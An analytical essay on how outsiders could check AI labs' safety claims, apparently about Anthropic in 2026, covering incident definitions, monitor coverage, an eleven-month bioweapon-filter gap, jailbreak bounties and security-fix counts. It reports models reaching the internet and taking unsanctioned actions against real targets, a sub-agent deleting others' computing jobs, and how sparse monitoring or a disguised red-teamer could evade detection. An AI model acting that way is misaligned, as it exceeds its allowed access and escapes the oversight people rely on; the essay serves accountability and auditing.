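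The number of incidents also depends on how a company defines "incident". Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that a later search found four evaluations in which models had reached the open internet. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, puts the number of times a model had unintended internet access at 141,006. A company could therefore truthfully report three incidents, four, or more than 141,000, and a claim of "no incidents" means little until the company defines the term.

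AISI had an incident of its own in July. It had deliberately given several models internet access and ran one challenge 122 times. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets, 17 of them by Mythos 5. AISI ran the tests and had the transcripts, so it could publish an account of the incident on 4 August without relying on Anthropic. When Anthropic published a report on its models' risks ten days later, it still hadn't reviewed those transcripts.

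Anthropic monitors some of its internal traffic very little. rud.is describes one monitor that examines only 0.2% of a large category of internal requests, which includes those where the cyber incidents took place. If a model misbehaved in 50 separate requests in that category, the monitor would have about a 10% chance of examining at least one of them. In another case, which was not monitored at all, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task, and one of the sub-agents it created deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff noticed only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against.

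The least a lab could usefully disclose is how it defines an incident and what share of traffic it monitors. A detection test would be better. An outside body would use an approved account to carry out 20 agreed acts of misuse on dummy systems, then publish how many the lab caught. Reading a random sample of logs is less useful because misuse is rare. If one conversation in 100,000 is malicious, a reviewer who reads 1,000 has about a 1% chance of seeing a malicious one.

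Some claims of absence are about motives. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents". Outsiders can't check his reasons, but a dated list of incidents, with a published definition of what counts as one, would show whether anything serious had happened shortly before the decision.

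### The eleven-month gap

Anthropic uses automatic filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters hadn't run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the disclosure.

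The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so Anthropic had no record of what the filters would have caught. The contractors' employers had vetted them, and Anthropic wrote that many of these employers "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". *CB Threat Models* explains that CB-1 concerns help for people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, who want to make known chemical or biological weapons.

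Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026, published while the gap was still open, rated the risk from its models in this area as very low. Anthropic has since raised that rating to low, explaining that it hadn't considered the feedback platforms in the February report. METR (2026) reviewed only the report's section on automated research, so its review wouldn't have caught the gap. A contractor might have noticed a model answering a dangerous question, but would be unlikely to know that a filter should have stopped it. Realistically, only Anthropic could have discovered and reported the full extent of the gap.

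After discovering the gap, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which contractors deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

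That conclusion is probably right, but the search could have missed a careful attacker hiding in the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic wrote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer. A red-teamer's dangerous questions would have looked like ordinary work. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 flagged ones and none was malicious, up to about 35 of the 378 could still have been malicious. Reading the rest would have taken a few people a few days.

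The conversations were short, but that is also only partly reassuring. The contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, so one person could have spread a long series of questions across many conversations. Anthropic could say whether it reviewed each person's conversations together. It could also show how well the search worked by publishing how many red-teaming transcripts Sonnet 5 flagged, and how many it missed, among those known to contain harmful biology.

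An outside auditor could have found the gap by drawing exchanges at random from all of Anthropic's traffic and asking for proof that the filter had run on each. If the feedback platforms made up 1% of the traffic, a sample of 300 exchanges would have had a 95% chance of including at least one with no filter. The auditor would have to draw the sample from records of computer use, because Anthropic's own list of places to check had left out the platforms.

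An outside tip revealed another failure on the same platforms. In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its biology filters. This was at the very start of Project Glasswing, when Anthropic was telling the public that only selected organisations could use the model. The company ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and found no theft of the model or of customer data.

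Anthropic didn't have to reveal all this, and thezvi ended up thinking moderately better of the company, assuming it isn't leaving out the worst. Readers can't check that assumption. Anthropic thinks the gap suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for an outside review of the report but hadn't done so.

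Anthropic used Mythos 5 to compare the draft report with internal messages, documents and code. The model's review, which took 24 minutes, described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an important incident. To its credit, Anthropic published these criticisms, but it also made the model and chose what the model could see. Readers would have much better evidence if an outside body ran the same check with a different company's model.

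### Biology programs and private bounties

Some biologists need answers that the filters block, so labs can give approved users an exemption. *CB Threat Models* lists controls on such exemptions among Mythos Preview's safeguards. These exemptions resemble the restricted programs for security work, but there seem to be no published figures on how many organisations have one or how they have used it.

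Delaying publication wouldn't make a recipe for a pathogen safe to release, because nobody can patch the human body the way they can patch software. The safest useful figures for a lab to publish are the numbers of exemptions from its filters that it has granted, refused and withdrawn. An outside body with the right clearances could also test whether the filters still work for people without an exemption.

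Outsiders can already check part of some biology claims. After launching Fable 5, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests, and wrote that the new version would "still generally trigger" for harmful ones. Any biologist can test the first claim by asking Fable 5 ordinary questions from their own work. Testing the second requires a secret set of dangerous questions, and Anthropic should report a percentage instead of saying "generally".

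Whether a model meets a danger threshold also depends on how the threshold is worded. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological weapon used to cover models that can "significantly help" an attacker. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic reported in August that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. They may well have met the old one, so Anthropic should have reported its conclusion under both.

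*CB Threat Models* also lists a bug bounty. In this kind of bounty, a lab pays people who get past a model's safeguards, often with a prize for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that works on a whole set of forbidden questions. Many of these bounties are private, and participants have to keep their findings secret. If nobody wins, it could mean the safeguards are strong, few people took part, or the prize was too small.

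Anthropic gave an unusually full account of one such test in early 2025. About 180 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of its classifiers, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then let the public attack a newer version, and within a week four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had changed the newer version to refuse fewer harmless questions, so the result doesn't prove that the first group was too small, but it's a good reason to be cautious about a private bounty that nobody wins. At a minimum, a lab should publish the number of participants, the hours they spent, the prize, the rules for winning and the number of successful attacks.

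### 18,000 fixes inside Anthropic

In November Anthropic announced that it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives the figure without a time period, a breakdown by severity or a definition of "issue". No outside maintainer has to accept these fixes, and outsiders can't see the code.

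If a company runs 3,000 internal services that all use the same faulty library, updating the library could count as one fix or as 3,000. An "issue" could be anything from a password left unchanged for a year to a flaw that would let someone steal a model. The number of fixes also doesn't show how much work remains. Fixing 18,000 issues out of 19,000 would be excellent, but if there were 100,000, most would remain.

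Anthropic could publish its rule for counting issues, the period covered, the number of issues fixed and still open at each level of severity, and the age of the oldest critical issue still open. None of this would show an attacker where to look. An auditor could then pick 100 of the fixes at random and check that each was real.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists as completed a goal of writing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. The evidence given is that staff finished the report and sent it to the company's leadership. Anthropic could easily publish the report's table of contents and a hash of the full text. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could confirm that the report exists and covers what Anthropic promised.

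A break-in test would give better evidence of security than any count of fixes. According to rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. If an outside team ran a similar test every year, with the same number of people and days, and published how many serious weaknesses it found, outsiders could see whether the thousands of fixes had made Anthropic harder to attack.
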